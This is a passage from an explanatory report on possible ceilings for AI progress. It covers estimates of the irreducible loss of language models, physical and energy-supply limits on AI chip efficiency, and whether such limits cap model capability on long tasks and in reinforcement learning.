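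Badger and Neligeorge also tried a different way to estimate entropy. An ordinary model predicts each token from only the text before it. They added a second network that gives the model a short summary of the whole passage, and they counted the bits in the summary as part of the total. In one early version, the summary alone took 5.5 nats per token, while an ordinary model needed only 2.6 in total. Combining a much smaller summary with ordinary next-token prediction beat standard models trained with similar resources. This method could lower estimates using fewer resources, but like an ordinary model's loss, its total is only an upper bound on the entropy.

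In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2026) repeated Shannon's game with four language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. For the main comparison, they took 30,000 long passages for each model from C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, and measured how the loss per character changed as the model saw more preceding text. At 100 characters of context, the results were within Shannon's bounds. Beyond 1,000 characters, three of the four models agreed almost perfectly, and the loss was still falling at about 10,000 characters.

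Shannon thought that the entropy would level off after around 100 characters. Wolfgang Hilberg later argued that Shannon's data instead fitted a pattern in which entropy falls in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of preceding characters. If so, an entropy of 1 bit after 100 characters would fall to 0.1 bits after 10,000, and would approach zero with unlimited context. Scheibner and colleagues measured a loss that fell much more slowly than Hilberg's pattern, but they found no sign of it levelling off on web pages. It did seem to level off on poems, though those tests used at most half as much context.

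The same study found direct evidence of long-range structure without a language model. On the C4 pages, characters thousands of positions apart were still slightly related, and doubling the distance weakened the relationship by only about 8%. Such relationships can also arise through chains of shorter-range ones, so they don't prove that distant text helps prediction. The falling loss is stronger evidence, because a model can benefit from distant text only if that text contains useful information.

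If loss keeps falling as context grows, it doesn't give a single value for the entropy rate. Badger and Neligeorge argue that the rate must be above zero because a writer always has some freedom in how to continue. That is convincing for text of ordinary length, but Hilberg's conjecture is about what happens as context grows without limit. A writer could have some freedom at every point while the average amount keeps shrinking. The irreducible loss therefore depends on how much context a model can use, and a model that can use more has a lower floor on the same text.

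*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) connects this effect to the amount of training data. The argument has four steps:

1. The relationship between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, in proportion to n^−b.
2. With P training tokens, random noise in the data is about 1/√P. A model can learn only relationships stronger than this, so the longest context it can use grows as P^(1/(2b)).
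3. More context brings the entropy of the next token closer to its limit, and the remaining gap shrinks as n^−c.
4. The reducible loss therefore falls as P^(−c/(2b)).

Cagnetta and colleagues measured b and c on two collections of text. For WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, b was 0.94 and c was 0.27, so the predicted exponent was 0.14. For a set of simple stories written by AI, the predicted exponent was 0.19. Both predictions closely matched the losses of models the team trained on different amounts of data. With these exponents, halving the reducible loss takes about 125 times as much data for WikiText and 36 times as much for the stories.

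The theory predicts how fast the loss falls but not the limiting entropy it approaches, which appears in the equations only as an unknown constant. Cagnetta and colleagues also could not measure c by counting how often each continuation occurs, because there are too many possible contexts. They estimated it from the losses of trained models, which are again upper bounds on the entropy. When they rescaled their results to compare different context lengths, they treated the entropy's limit as close to zero, and the curves still lined up well. That fits the lack of a plateau on web pages, although the result covers only the range they tested.

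### Whether the law bends at large scale

Extrapolating to a floor also assumes that larger models will follow the same curve. Yan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?*, argue that the loss falls more slowly than expected in very large models because only part of it follows a power law. For each token, they counted how many wrong tokens the model rated above the right one. They then split the loss into three parts:

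- Error-entropy is the entropy of these rankings, and falls as the model learns to put the right token first.
- Self-alignment measures how well the model's probabilities match how often it ranks the right token at each position.
- Confidence measures how much probability the model gives to right tokens overall, and enters the formula with a minus sign.

In tests of 32 models spanning five orders of magnitude in size, error-entropy was the only part of the loss that fell consistently as models grew. It made up almost 90% of the loss in small models but a smaller share in large ones, where more of the loss came from parts that did not improve with size.

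Error-entropy mostly had only a small advantage over ordinary loss. Across all the models, a power law explained 90% of the variation in error-entropy on C4 and 87% of the variation in loss. For two of the three model families, ordinary loss gave a slightly better fit on C4. More importantly, Yan and colleagues fitted power laws without a constant like E. Even a loss that follows the Chinchilla law exactly will always seem to slow down compared with a curve that has no floor. Their results therefore do not show whether the loss of large models also departs from a law that includes such a constant.

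Error-entropy is the quantity Shannon used as his upper bound, with a language model in place of a person. It cannot fall below the entropy of the text, so if that entropy is above zero, error-entropy must eventually stop following its power law too.

Some scaling laws do extrapolate far past the data they were fitted to, by a factor of 300 in a May 2026 blog post by Will Held that *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) cites. But a law can hold over that range and still give the wrong floor, because curves with different floors separate slowly.

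The newest evidence from very large models comes from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. His *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026) gives the losses of the company's models and proposes that all developers report this measure. The losses are for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and were measured on held-out code from OpenAI's own software. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and a recent model about 0.76. All three are far below the Chinchilla study's 1.69, probably because code is more predictable than the text in that study.

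*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, but by about 0.156 a year after February 2026. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) takes the data as support for its title claim. A forecaster who fitted a floor to the models released before 2026 would probably have put it just below the losses of the time, and the newer models would soon have fallen below it.

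The slow period may reflect where OpenAI directed its effort. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, because the company's progress came mainly from later stages of training. GPT-4.5, a larger model released between them, scored about as well as the later GPT-5.5, which suggests that the other models were not close to a floor on loss.

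Part of the pattern could also be measurement error. OpenAI changed its tokenizer with GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the figures may not correct for this. If the newer tokens are longer, uncorrected loss would make the later models look worse than they are and the slow period look flatter. The set of held-out code is also small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the graph may be an artefact, which Mowshowitz doubts but considers possible. The graph also plots loss against date, not compute, so it can't show whether loss still follows the scaling law.

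### Comparison with the Carnot bound

The rule that loss cannot fall below entropy is as certain as the Carnot bound. But an engineer can calculate the Carnot bound before anyone builds the engine, by measuring the temperatures in the formula. The only way to estimate the entropy of text is to build better and better predictors and guess where their loss will level off.

Theory has not yet replaced that guess. Cagnetta and colleagues explain how the reducible loss shrinks with more data. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026), which analyses scaling with limited resources, also measures loss as the excess over the best possible predictor. Neither paper calculates that predictor's loss.

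The uncertainty in the floor is large compared with the distance a forecaster wants to measure. For a model with Chinchilla's loss of 1.94, the headroom (loss divided by floor) is 1.07 if the floor is 1.82 and 1.15 if it is 1.69. If the true floor were half of 1.69, the headroom would be 2.3, or 1.2 doublings. If the entropy keeps falling towards zero as models use more context, there is no fixed headroom.

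Experiments can show that an estimate of irreducible loss is too high, but not that it is too low. If the estimate is too high, a better model can eventually reach a lower loss, as GPT-5.5 and its successors might have done with an estimate fitted to OpenAI's earlier losses. If it is too low, models will level off above it, and researchers will not be able to tell whether they have reached the entropy of the text or only the limit of their present methods.

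## Energy limits as a ceiling for AI computing

Every operation on a chip turns some electricity into heat, so the efficiency of chips, in FLOP per joule, determines how much computing a given power supply can support. Physics limits this efficiency. Engineers can estimate the limit from the properties of transistors and wires, whereas researchers estimate the irreducible loss by fitting a curve to past progress. But estimates of how much efficiency can still improve range from a factor of two to several hundred thousand, because they rest on different assumptions about what chip designers can change.

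### The Landauer limit

In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information has a minimum energy cost. The argument uses the same law as the Carnot bound, that total entropy never falls:

1. A memory cell holds one bit, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1.
2. Erasing the bit means setting the cell to 0 whatever it held before. The cell then has one possible state instead of two, so its entropy falls by k ln 2, where k is the Boltzmann constant.
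3. The entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least the same amount.
4. Surroundings at temperature T gain entropy Q/T when they absorb heat Q, so the erasure must release at least kT ln 2 of heat.

The Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit, is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 K. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip launched in 2022, uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules for one 16-bit operation, or 250 million times that minimum. But one operation erases many bits. If it erased 500, roughly the number of transistors that switch in a very simple 16-bit multiplier, the limit would allow 7 × 10¹⁷ operations per joule. That is 500,000 times the H100's efficiency, so efficiency could double about 19 more times before reaching the limit.

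Real chips cannot come close to the Landauer limit of kT ln 2, partly because they have to be reliable. The chance that thermal motion carries an electron over an energy barrier of height E is about e^(−E/kT), which is one half for a barrier of kT ln 2. The H100 has 80 billion transistors and runs at 1.83 billion clock cycles a second, which gives about 1.5 × 10²⁰ chances for an error every second. Limiting it to one error a year would take a barrier of about 64 kT, or 92 times the Landauer limit.

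A signal must also charge the wire it travels along and the transistors at the other end. Frank and Edwards (2023), in *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS*, estimate that this and other overheads multiply the energy by 30 to 40. CMOS is the standard way of building chips, with transistors in complementary pairs. Based on the industry's roadmap, Frank and Edwards expect the energy of a typical logic signal to reach a minimum of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules around 2030, 70,000 times the Landauer limit.

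Conventional circuits turn all the energy they draw from the power supply into heat because they switch abruptly. They connect a wire straight to the supply to write a 1 and straight to ground to write a 0.

### A model of the best conventional chip

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how efficient conventional chips could become. Their model splits the energy of one operation into two terms, one for switching transistors and one for charging wires:

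energy per operation = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

Q is the energy per switch, and N is the number of switches per operation. C is the capacitance of a metre of wire (the charge it stores per volt), L is the average length of a wire, and V is the supply voltage. The model assumes one charged wire per switch, so N has the same range in both terms.

| Quantity | Range for an ideal chip | Where the range comes from |
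|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch, Q | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ J | 10 to 350 times the Landauer limit, for reliability |
| Switches per 4-bit operation, N | 30 to 3,000 | The smallest multiplier circuits, plus overhead |
| Wire capacitance, C | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ F/m | From a tenth of today's value up to today's value |
| Wire length, L | 12.5 to 190 nm | Five times the spacing of future transistors |
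| Supply voltage, V | 0.1 to 0.6 V | About 0.7 V today |

The range for N is based on a simple circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers. It needs 96 transistors for its AND gates and 272 for its adders, 368 in total. Ho and colleagues round this down to 300 because designers can often save a few, then assume that only a tenth of them switch in a given operation, which gives the lower figure of 30. The upper figure of 3,000 assumes that the circuit has ten times as many transistors, mostly for control, and that all of them switch.

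Wires have a separate term because shrinking them does not reduce their capacitance per unit length, which stayed at about 2 picofarads per centimetre from 2007 to 2022. Better insulation could lower it by a factor of four at most. Ho and colleagues leave out leakage because 80 billion modern low-leakage transistors would waste only about 0.01 watts.

With the middle value of each range (on a logarithmic scale), switching uses 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation and wires use 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁷, which allows about 9 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. Ho and colleagues instead drew many random combinations from the ranges and got a geometric mean of 4.7 × 10¹⁵. Their figure is lower because whenever one of the terms is high, it dominates the total.

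Halving the voltage cuts the wire term to a quarter. But a transistor needs at least 60 millivolts to change its current tenfold, so at 0.1 volts it could carry at most 46 times as much current when on as when off. Ho and colleagues reject a theoretical minimum of 36 millivolts because the on-to-off ratio would be only 4. They cite research that found the lowest energy use at around 0.2 volts, and another paper that puts the practical minimum at 0.5 volts. At 0.5 volts, with every other quantity at its middle value, the ceiling falls from 9 × 10¹⁵ to 3.5 × 10¹⁵.

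All these figures are for 4-bit arithmetic. In a simple multiplier, the number of transistors grows with the square of the number of bits, so a 16-bit operation uses 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one. Ho and colleagues therefore put the 16-bit ceiling at 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per joule. The H100 performs 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP per joule, which leaves room for about a 200-fold improvement. The standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five, so the likely range is about 40-fold to 1,000-fold.

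### The latest date for conventional chips

The energy efficiency of leading AI chips has grown by about 40% a year, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). At that rate, efficiency doubles about every two years, and headroom of 200 would last about 16 years from the H100, until 2038. Headroom of 40 would last 11 years, until 2033, and headroom of 1,000 would last 21, until 2043. The highest headroom estimate is 25 times the lowest, but the dates differ by only ten years because efficiency has been growing quickly.

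A 2026 chip changes the calculation. Nvidia lists its Rubin GPU at 4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. AgentWiki's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin* gives its power as about 1.8 or 2.3 kilowatts, depending on the version, which works out to 1.7 to 2.2 × 10¹² FLOP per joule. Nvidia's specifications for a complete 100-megawatt site with 40,000 of these GPUs work out to 1.6 × 10¹² FLOP per joule, so the wiki's figures are plausible.

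| Arithmetic | Ceiling (FLOP per joule) | H100 | Rubin | Rubin's headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ | 1.4 × 10¹² | 1.7–2.2 × 10¹² | 130–170 |
| 8-bit | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 2.8 × 10¹² | 7.6–9.7 × 10¹² | 120–155 |
| 4-bit | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ | not supported | 1.5–1.9 × 10¹³ | 240–310 |

In the four years between the H100 and Rubin, 16-bit efficiency rose by only 5–12% a year. At 16 bits, Rubin is no more efficient than Meta's MTIA chip, which Epoch AI put at up to 2.1 × 10¹² in 2024. Efficiency at 8 bits rose by 28–36% a year. Moving from 8-bit arithmetic on the H100 to 4-bit on Rubin raised efficiency by 52–62% a year.

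Performance at 16 bits has grown slowly because Nvidia shifted to less precise arithmetic, not because it is near a ceiling. The same thing happened earlier at 32 bits. Designers cannot keep reducing precision for long, since after 4 bits it can be halved only twice more, to 2 bits and then 1.

The efficiency trend of 40% a year may still hold when developers can choose the precision. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest AI data center doubles every seven months, and Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that its power doubles every ten months. These rates imply that efficiency grows by 43% a year.

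If efficiency grows by 40% a year from Rubin's level, it will reach the ceiling around 2041 at 16 bits and around 2043 at 4 bits. The latest date is therefore three to five years later than it was when projected from the H100. If 16-bit efficiency kept growing at only 5–12% a year, it would reach the ceiling in 43 to 99 years.

### Why other estimates leave much less headroom

In 2023 Frank and Edwards estimated that conventional chips were only about a factor of ten from their ultimate limit. Their chart shows room for a twofold gain on the industry's roadmap and perhaps another fourfold gain before thermal noise becomes a problem. In *Industry perspective* (2025), they report that public roadmaps project only about a twofold gain in gate-level efficiency over the next dozen years, or 6% a year. The estimates differ so much partly because the tenfold figure is the distance to the ultimate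 limit, while the twofold figure is the gain projected over a fixed period.

| Estimate | What it covers | Remaining factor |
|---|---|---|
| Industry roadmaps | Energy per logic gate, as planned for the next dozen years | 2 |
| Frank and Edwards, 2023 | Energy per switch before thermal noise causes errors | 8–10 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2023 | A whole 16-bit operation on an ideal conventional chip | 200 (40–1,000) |
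| Landauer limit | Erasing 500 bits per operation | 500,000 |

Chips can also become more efficient by using fewer switches for each useful operation. Frank and Edwards compare two supercomputers that were each the world's fastest, ASCI Red in 1997 and Frontier in 2022. Frontier did about 42,000 times as much computing per joule. Better transistors account for a factor of 200, and better design of the whole system for a factor of 208. If design gains continued at that pace, 24% a year, while transistors improved only 6% a year, total efficiency would still grow by 31% a year.

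But different measures explain only part of the gap between 10 and 200. If a tenth of the H100's transistors switch in each clock cycle, a 16-bit operation takes about 15,000 switches of 4.8 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules each, including the wires. The ceiling calculated by Ho and colleagues corresponds to about 4,800 switches of 7 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules each. To reach it, designers would have to cut the number of switches to a third and the energy per switch by a factor of about 70. If Frank and Edwards are right that the energy per switch can fall only tenfold, the headroom is about 30-fold, and growth of 40% a year could last only until about 2032.

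The disagreement is mainly about how far voltage and wire length can fall. Ho and colleagues allow for voltages and wire lengths far below anything on the roadmap, whereas Frank and Edwards start from the transistors that manufacturers expect to build. The predicted end of transistor shrinking has been postponed repeatedly, which suggests that a roadmap can underestimate progress. But even if a chip that runs on 0.1 volts is physically possible, engineers may be unable to make one work reliably.

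Frank also has a commercial interest in the answer. He made the 2023 estimate at Sandia, an American government laboratory, but now works for Vaire Computing, a London start-up developing an alternative to conventional logic. The 2025 article says this alternative will "inevitably" underpin the industry. But the factor of two comes from the industry's roadmap, and Frank gave nearly the same figure in *Continued Efficiency Scaling of General Digital Compute via Reversible Computing* (2022), while he was still at Sandia.

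Frank has been forecasting when computing will reach its energy limits for more than twenty years. In *Reversible Computing*, Frank (2004) suggested that leakage might keep conventional transistors from using less than about 5 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules per switch. That was a tenth of the energy they used at the time, and he expected the industry to reach it in four to eight years. He put the limit for reliable switching at a hundredth of the energy used at the time, and expected the industry to reach it in 8 to 15 years.

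By his later figures, transistors reached 5 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules only around 2022, after 18 years. In 2023 they still used about ten times as much energy per switch as the reliability limit, which he had expected them to reach by 2019 at the latest. His estimate of that limit has barely changed, but the energy per switch fell much more slowly than he had assumed. The leakage limit was probably too pessimistic, since he now sees room for improvement beyond it.

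### Reversible computing

The Landauer limit applies only when a computer erases information. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. The other three pairs of inputs all give 0, so a circuit that keeps only the output loses information. A reversible circuit keeps enough information to run every step backwards. Nobody knows of a minimum energy for such a step.

Avoiding erasure saves little unless the circuit also stops turning its signal energy into heat. Charging a wire of capacitance C abruptly to a voltage V wastes ½CV² in the wire's resistance, R, however small that resistance is. If the supply instead raises the voltage steadily over a time t much longer than RC, the current stays small and the heat is:

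heat = (RC/t) × CV²

When t is 100 times RC, the circuit wastes 1% of CV² instead of 50%. Engineers call this slow charging adiabatic switching. The supply can then lower the voltage just as slowly and recover the stored energy, which requires a resonator, a circuit in which energy swings back and forth. Frank and Edwards report a simulated resonator that would lose about 0.2% of its energy per cycle, but the simulation used a simplified model of the chip the resonator has to drive.

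Transistors that switch more slowly do less work per second. They also have more time to leak, so beyond some point slowing down further wastes more energy than it saves. Frank and Edwards calculated this trade-off for transistors on the industry's roadmap. With ordinary voltages, adiabatic circuits did up to 21 times as much switching for the same power. With the best voltage, the advantage rose to about 100 times, and to about 400 times in some comparisons.

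The largest gains came at very low power. The 21-fold gain was for a chip that used 0.18 watts per square centimetre, while an H100 uses about 86. At 0.18 watts, a conventional chip would do about 1/480 of the H100's work per unit of area, and a 21-fold gain would raise that to about 4%. An owner would therefore need more than 20 times as much silicon to match the H100's work with a twentieth of the energy.

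Using slower circuits to save energy would be a very bad bargain at 2023 prices. Ho and colleagues calculate that an H100 cost about $30,000 and used about $3,000 worth of electricity over five years. Frank and Edwards expect slow circuits to become more attractive in chips with many stacked layers, because such chips would overheat if all their transistors ran at full power. But the layers would still have to become much cheaper.

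Reversible circuits also need extra gates to preserve information. The simulated gains are for raw switching, so this overhead would reduce the gain in useful arithmetic. Designers also lack mature software for laying out these circuits.

Physical demonstrations of reversible computing have so far been small. Researchers made the first reversible processors in the late 1990s, and Sandia sent a test chip for manufacture in 2020. In 2025, Vaire produced a prototype called Ice River using an ordinary 22-nanometre process, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing*. In AI Infra Summit's *Introduction to Near-Zero Energy Computing* (2025), Vaire says tests of its first chip confirmed that logic circuits can recover energy.

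Vaire wants its next chip to handle data at close to 1 gigahertz, about half the H100's clock speed. Its longer-term aim is an AI processor nearly 4,000 times as efficient as a conventional one, according to eeNews Europe's *Vaire co founders discuss adiabatic reversible computing*. If Vaire succeeded, the ceiling for conventional chips would no longer limit AI computing. The prototype shows that energy recovery works in a commercial process, but a test circuit is still far from a processor that competes with a GPU on speed and cost.

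### The world's energy supply

Developers can do more computing by using more efficient chips or more power. Ho and colleagues combined the two to estimate the largest possible training run. The world used about 5 × 10²⁰ joules of primary energy (the energy in fuels and other sources before conversion) in 2021. Multiplying that by an efficiency of 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per joule gives roughly 10³⁵ operations a year, or 10 billion times the training compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. The leading models of 2026 use about 10²⁶ operations, which leaves room for 30 doublings.

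Almost half of the distance to that bound depends on power. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the largest site, the New Carlisle data center that Amazon runs for Anthropic, at about 1,037 megawatts in November 2026. The record has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The table extends that trend to the output of the largest American power plant, then to national and world supply.

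| Supply | Power | Doublings from New Carlisle | Date at one doubling per ten months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest US power plant | 7 GW | 2.8 | Early 2029 |
| All US electricity | 506 GW | 8.9 | 2034 |
| All the world's electricity | 3,200 GW | 11.6 | 2036 |
| All the world's energy | 19,000 GW | 14.2 | 2038 |

Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use* (2026) gives the power plant's capacity. The American average follows from the 4,430 terawatt-hours generated in 2025, according to EIA's *U.S. electricity generation in 2025 hit a record, again* (2026). The world figure follows from data centers' use of 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, according to Brookings' *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape*. Total energy supply passed 600 × 10¹⁸ joules in 2025, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026*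 (2026).

Errors in these figures hardly affect the dates. Epoch AI's estimates of a site's power are usually within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, and an error of that size would move the dates by five months. American electricity generation grew by 2.8% in 2025, and eight more years at that rate would postpone the 2034 date by about three months. Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source* reports that fossil fuels supply 86% of primary energy and lose about two thirds of it in combustion. Accounting for that loss would bring the 2038 date forward by a year.

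The doubling time matters more. The largest site under construction that Epoch AI tracks, Microsoft's in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028, while the trend implies about 3,600 by then. If the record doubled only every 16 months, as these two sites suggest, it would match American electricity supply in 2038 and world energy supply in 2045. Companies could still start larger projects, since some sites take only months to build. Ostrovsky mentions a 140-megawatt data center that opened after 122 days.

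A single site also has to share the world's electricity with every other data center. According to Epoch AI, the world's AI data centers had a total capacity of about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and Ostrovsky reports that their power needs have roughly doubled each year. If that trend continued, they would need all the world's electricity by about 2032, four years before the largest site alone would.

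These dates show that the present growth in power cannot last much beyond the early 2030s, but it could slow sooner. Factories, homes and transport need electricity too, so AI would run into opposition and rising prices long before it used the entire supply. At 2.5 kilowatts each, including the rest of the site, the entire American electricity supply could run about 200 million Rubin GPUs. Even at the H100's 2023 price, those chips would also cost $6 trillion, not counting buildings or new power plants.

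The energy supply can also grow to meet demand, whereas atomic size and the speed of sound are fixed. Ostrovsky expects American supply to keep up with AI for now, because electricity costs little compared with chips. By the figures for the H100, tripling the price of electricity would raise the total cost of owning and running it by only 18%. Data centers could exceed 7 gigawatts by drawing on several power plants, and developers could train one model across several sites linked by optical fibre. The limit in the first row of the table is therefore the least likely of the four to stop the trend.

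### Comparison with earlier ceilings

The energy ceiling is better suited to forecasting than the irreducible loss because its inputs, such as voltage and capacitance, can be measured. It also has the same units as the trend, and efficiency has grown steadily enough to have a doubling time.

The ceiling depends heavily on assumptions about design, however. In the model by Ho and colleagues, the most optimistic value for every quantity gives a ceiling 45,000 times the H100's efficiency. The most pessimistic values give a ceiling almost equal to the H100's efficiency, which Rubin has already passed. Some values between these extremes are more plausible than others, but even the likely range of 40 to 1,000 times the H100's efficiency spans a factor of 25, about as large as the 24-fold correction to the 1980 lithography limit.

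The headroom is also large by historical standards. American steam plants had 0.7 doublings of efficiency left in 1960, while AI chips have about seven. That is closer to clock speeds, which stalled in 2005 when transistor gates were still six halvings from atomic size. The rough model based on AI Impacts' survey gives a 53% chance that something else will stop the growth in chip efficiency before it reaches a ceiling 15 years away.

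Supply voltage may signal a stall earlier than total efficiency does. Ho and colleagues' higher estimates require the voltage to fall well below 0.5 volts, but the 2022 roadmap they cite projects a drop only from about 0.7 volts to 0.6 by 2037. That would reduce the energy needed to charge a given wire by about a quarter in 15 years. At 0.6 volts, with every other input to the model at its middle value, the ceiling would be about 115 times the H100's efficiency.

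## Whether a ceiling on loss or energy is a ceiling on what AI can do

A forecaster who expects AI to stall because of the irreducible loss is relying on three steps:

1. A language model's loss has a floor.
2. What a model can do depends on its loss.
3. Ability will therefore level off as loss nears the floor.

The first step is true, although nobody knows where the floor is. The third follows only from a strong version of the second, in which ability depends on loss alone and small reductions in loss bring only small gains in ability. If ability were proportional to 1 divided by the reducible loss, for example, it would double each time the reducible loss halved and would never level off.

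### What average loss leaves out

Loss is an average over all tokens, but success at a task can depend on a few of them. Suppose a model writes a 1,000-token proof and gives the right token a probability of 10% at the one decisive step. If further training raises that to 90%, the model goes from usually failing to usually succeeding. The loss on that token falls from 2.30 nats to 0.11, but the average over the proof falls by only 0.002, less than 1% of Chinchilla's reducible loss.

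Some of the remaining loss may also have little to do with ability. Mathematicians can word a correct proof in many ways. A model at the floor could not predict which wording a writer chose, but it could still write a correct proof.

Ability can also rise while pretraining loss hardly changes, as happened at OpenAI between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* gives GPT-4 a time horizon of 4 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5, released before GPT-5.2, a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, which is about 34 times as long, or five doublings.

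### Small errors and long tasks

Even if better prediction only makes a model slightly more accurate at each step, the effect on long tasks can be large. If a model gets each step right with probability p and a single mistake ruins the task, it completes t steps with probability pᵗ. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this to calculate H, the number of steps a model can complete with a success rate of s:

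H = ln s / ln p

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

If a model's accuracy on single steps rises from 90% to 99%, then to 99.9% and 99.99%, a test of single steps would show gains of 9, 0.9 and 0.09 points, and progress would seem to have almost stopped. But each gain lets the model complete tasks about ten times as long, and task length has no maximum even though accuracy cannot exceed 100%.

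The same arithmetic can support pessimism. The AI researcher Yann LeCun made similar assumptions in a 2023 talk that included a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". If the error rate stays fixed, a model will almost certainly fail at a long enough task. Whether that matters depends on how far the error rate can fall.

To test this, Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. Each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, so failures come from carrying out the steps. They tested seven models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and required them to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best model had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.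 Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, though their first-turn accuracy hardly reflected this difference.

The researchers also measured the longest list of words that leading models of 2025 could add up correctly at least 80% of the time when given all the words at once. GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. By the formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to an accuracy per step of 99.99% and Gemini's to 99.81%, so a difference of less than 0.2 percentage points would explain an 18-fold difference in length. DeepSeek-V3, which has 670 billion parameters, could not handle more than six words when it had to answer without reasoning first.

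The running total is an artificial test. Sinha and colleagues describe success at it as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks, where a model also has to decide what to do.

### Errors that are not independent

The formula assumes that every step carries the same risk, whatever happened before. In the running-total test, however, models became less accurate as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of a model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong. The larger that share, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Very large models stayed almost perfect for 100 turns if the record was correct, but they too got worse if it contained errors. Errors in the record did not have this effect on models trained to reason before answering.

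When one error makes later errors more likely, a model can complete only shorter tasks. Checking its work lets it complete longer ones, because a model that runs its own program and repairs it when it fails can recover from a mistake that the formula would count as final.

A more serious problem for the formula is that models seem unable to do some tasks at all. METR reports that on tasks that take a human expert 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If GPT-5 had faced the same independent risk of failure in every minute of work, it would have succeeded in all six runs on at most 7% of these tasks. Many of its failures therefore came from tasks it could not do, and making fewer random slips would not have prevented them.

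### Ceilings in reinforcement learning

Much of the recent progress in AI has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a reward. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found that the success rate follows an S-curve with a ceiling:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)ᴮ)

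R is the success rate on held-out problems, R₀ is the rate at the start, C is the compute used so far and A is the ceiling. M is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B determines how steep the curve is. When B is about 2, a model has made 90% of its possible gain once C reaches 3M.

In most of the experiments, the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on math problems whose answers a program could check. They measured success on 1,000 other problems, with 16 attempts at each. In the longest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the results up to 100,000. Three repeated runs gave ceilings within about 0.02 of each other.

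The ceiling depended on how the researchers trained the model. Calculating the model's last layer with 32-bit numbers instead of less precise ones raised it from 52% to 61%. Larger batches of problems also raised it, as did letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000. A larger model had a much higher ceiling and overtook the smaller one using a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. A forecaster who had fitted the curve before the change in precision would have found a clear ceiling at 52%, and could not have told from the problems or the model's size that it could move.

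These limits are conditional, but not every change moves them. Khatri and colleagues combined their best choices into one recipe and then removed them one at a time. Most of the removals made training less efficient but hardly changed the ceiling. The experiments tested the curve only up to about three times the compute used to fit it. Over longer ranges, a fitted ceiling may be wrong in the same ways as in the earlier simulations of S-curves.

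### Tasks that cannot reach 100%

If some tasks have a maximum success rate below 100%, even a perfect model would sometimes fail. Majumdar (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, a working paper from the Indian Institute of Management Bangalore, argues that many tasks have such a limit. It defines a task's reliability ceiling as the share of the uncertainty about the right output that the input removes:

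reliability ceiling = 1 − H(Y|X) / H(Y)

H(Y) is the entropy of the output before anyone sees the request, and H(Y|X) is the entropy that remains afterwards. Suppose 16 outputs are equally likely, which is 4 bits of entropy, and the request narrows them to four equally likely outputs, which is 2 bits. The ceiling is then 0.5. No model can exceed it, because processing a request cannot add information to it.

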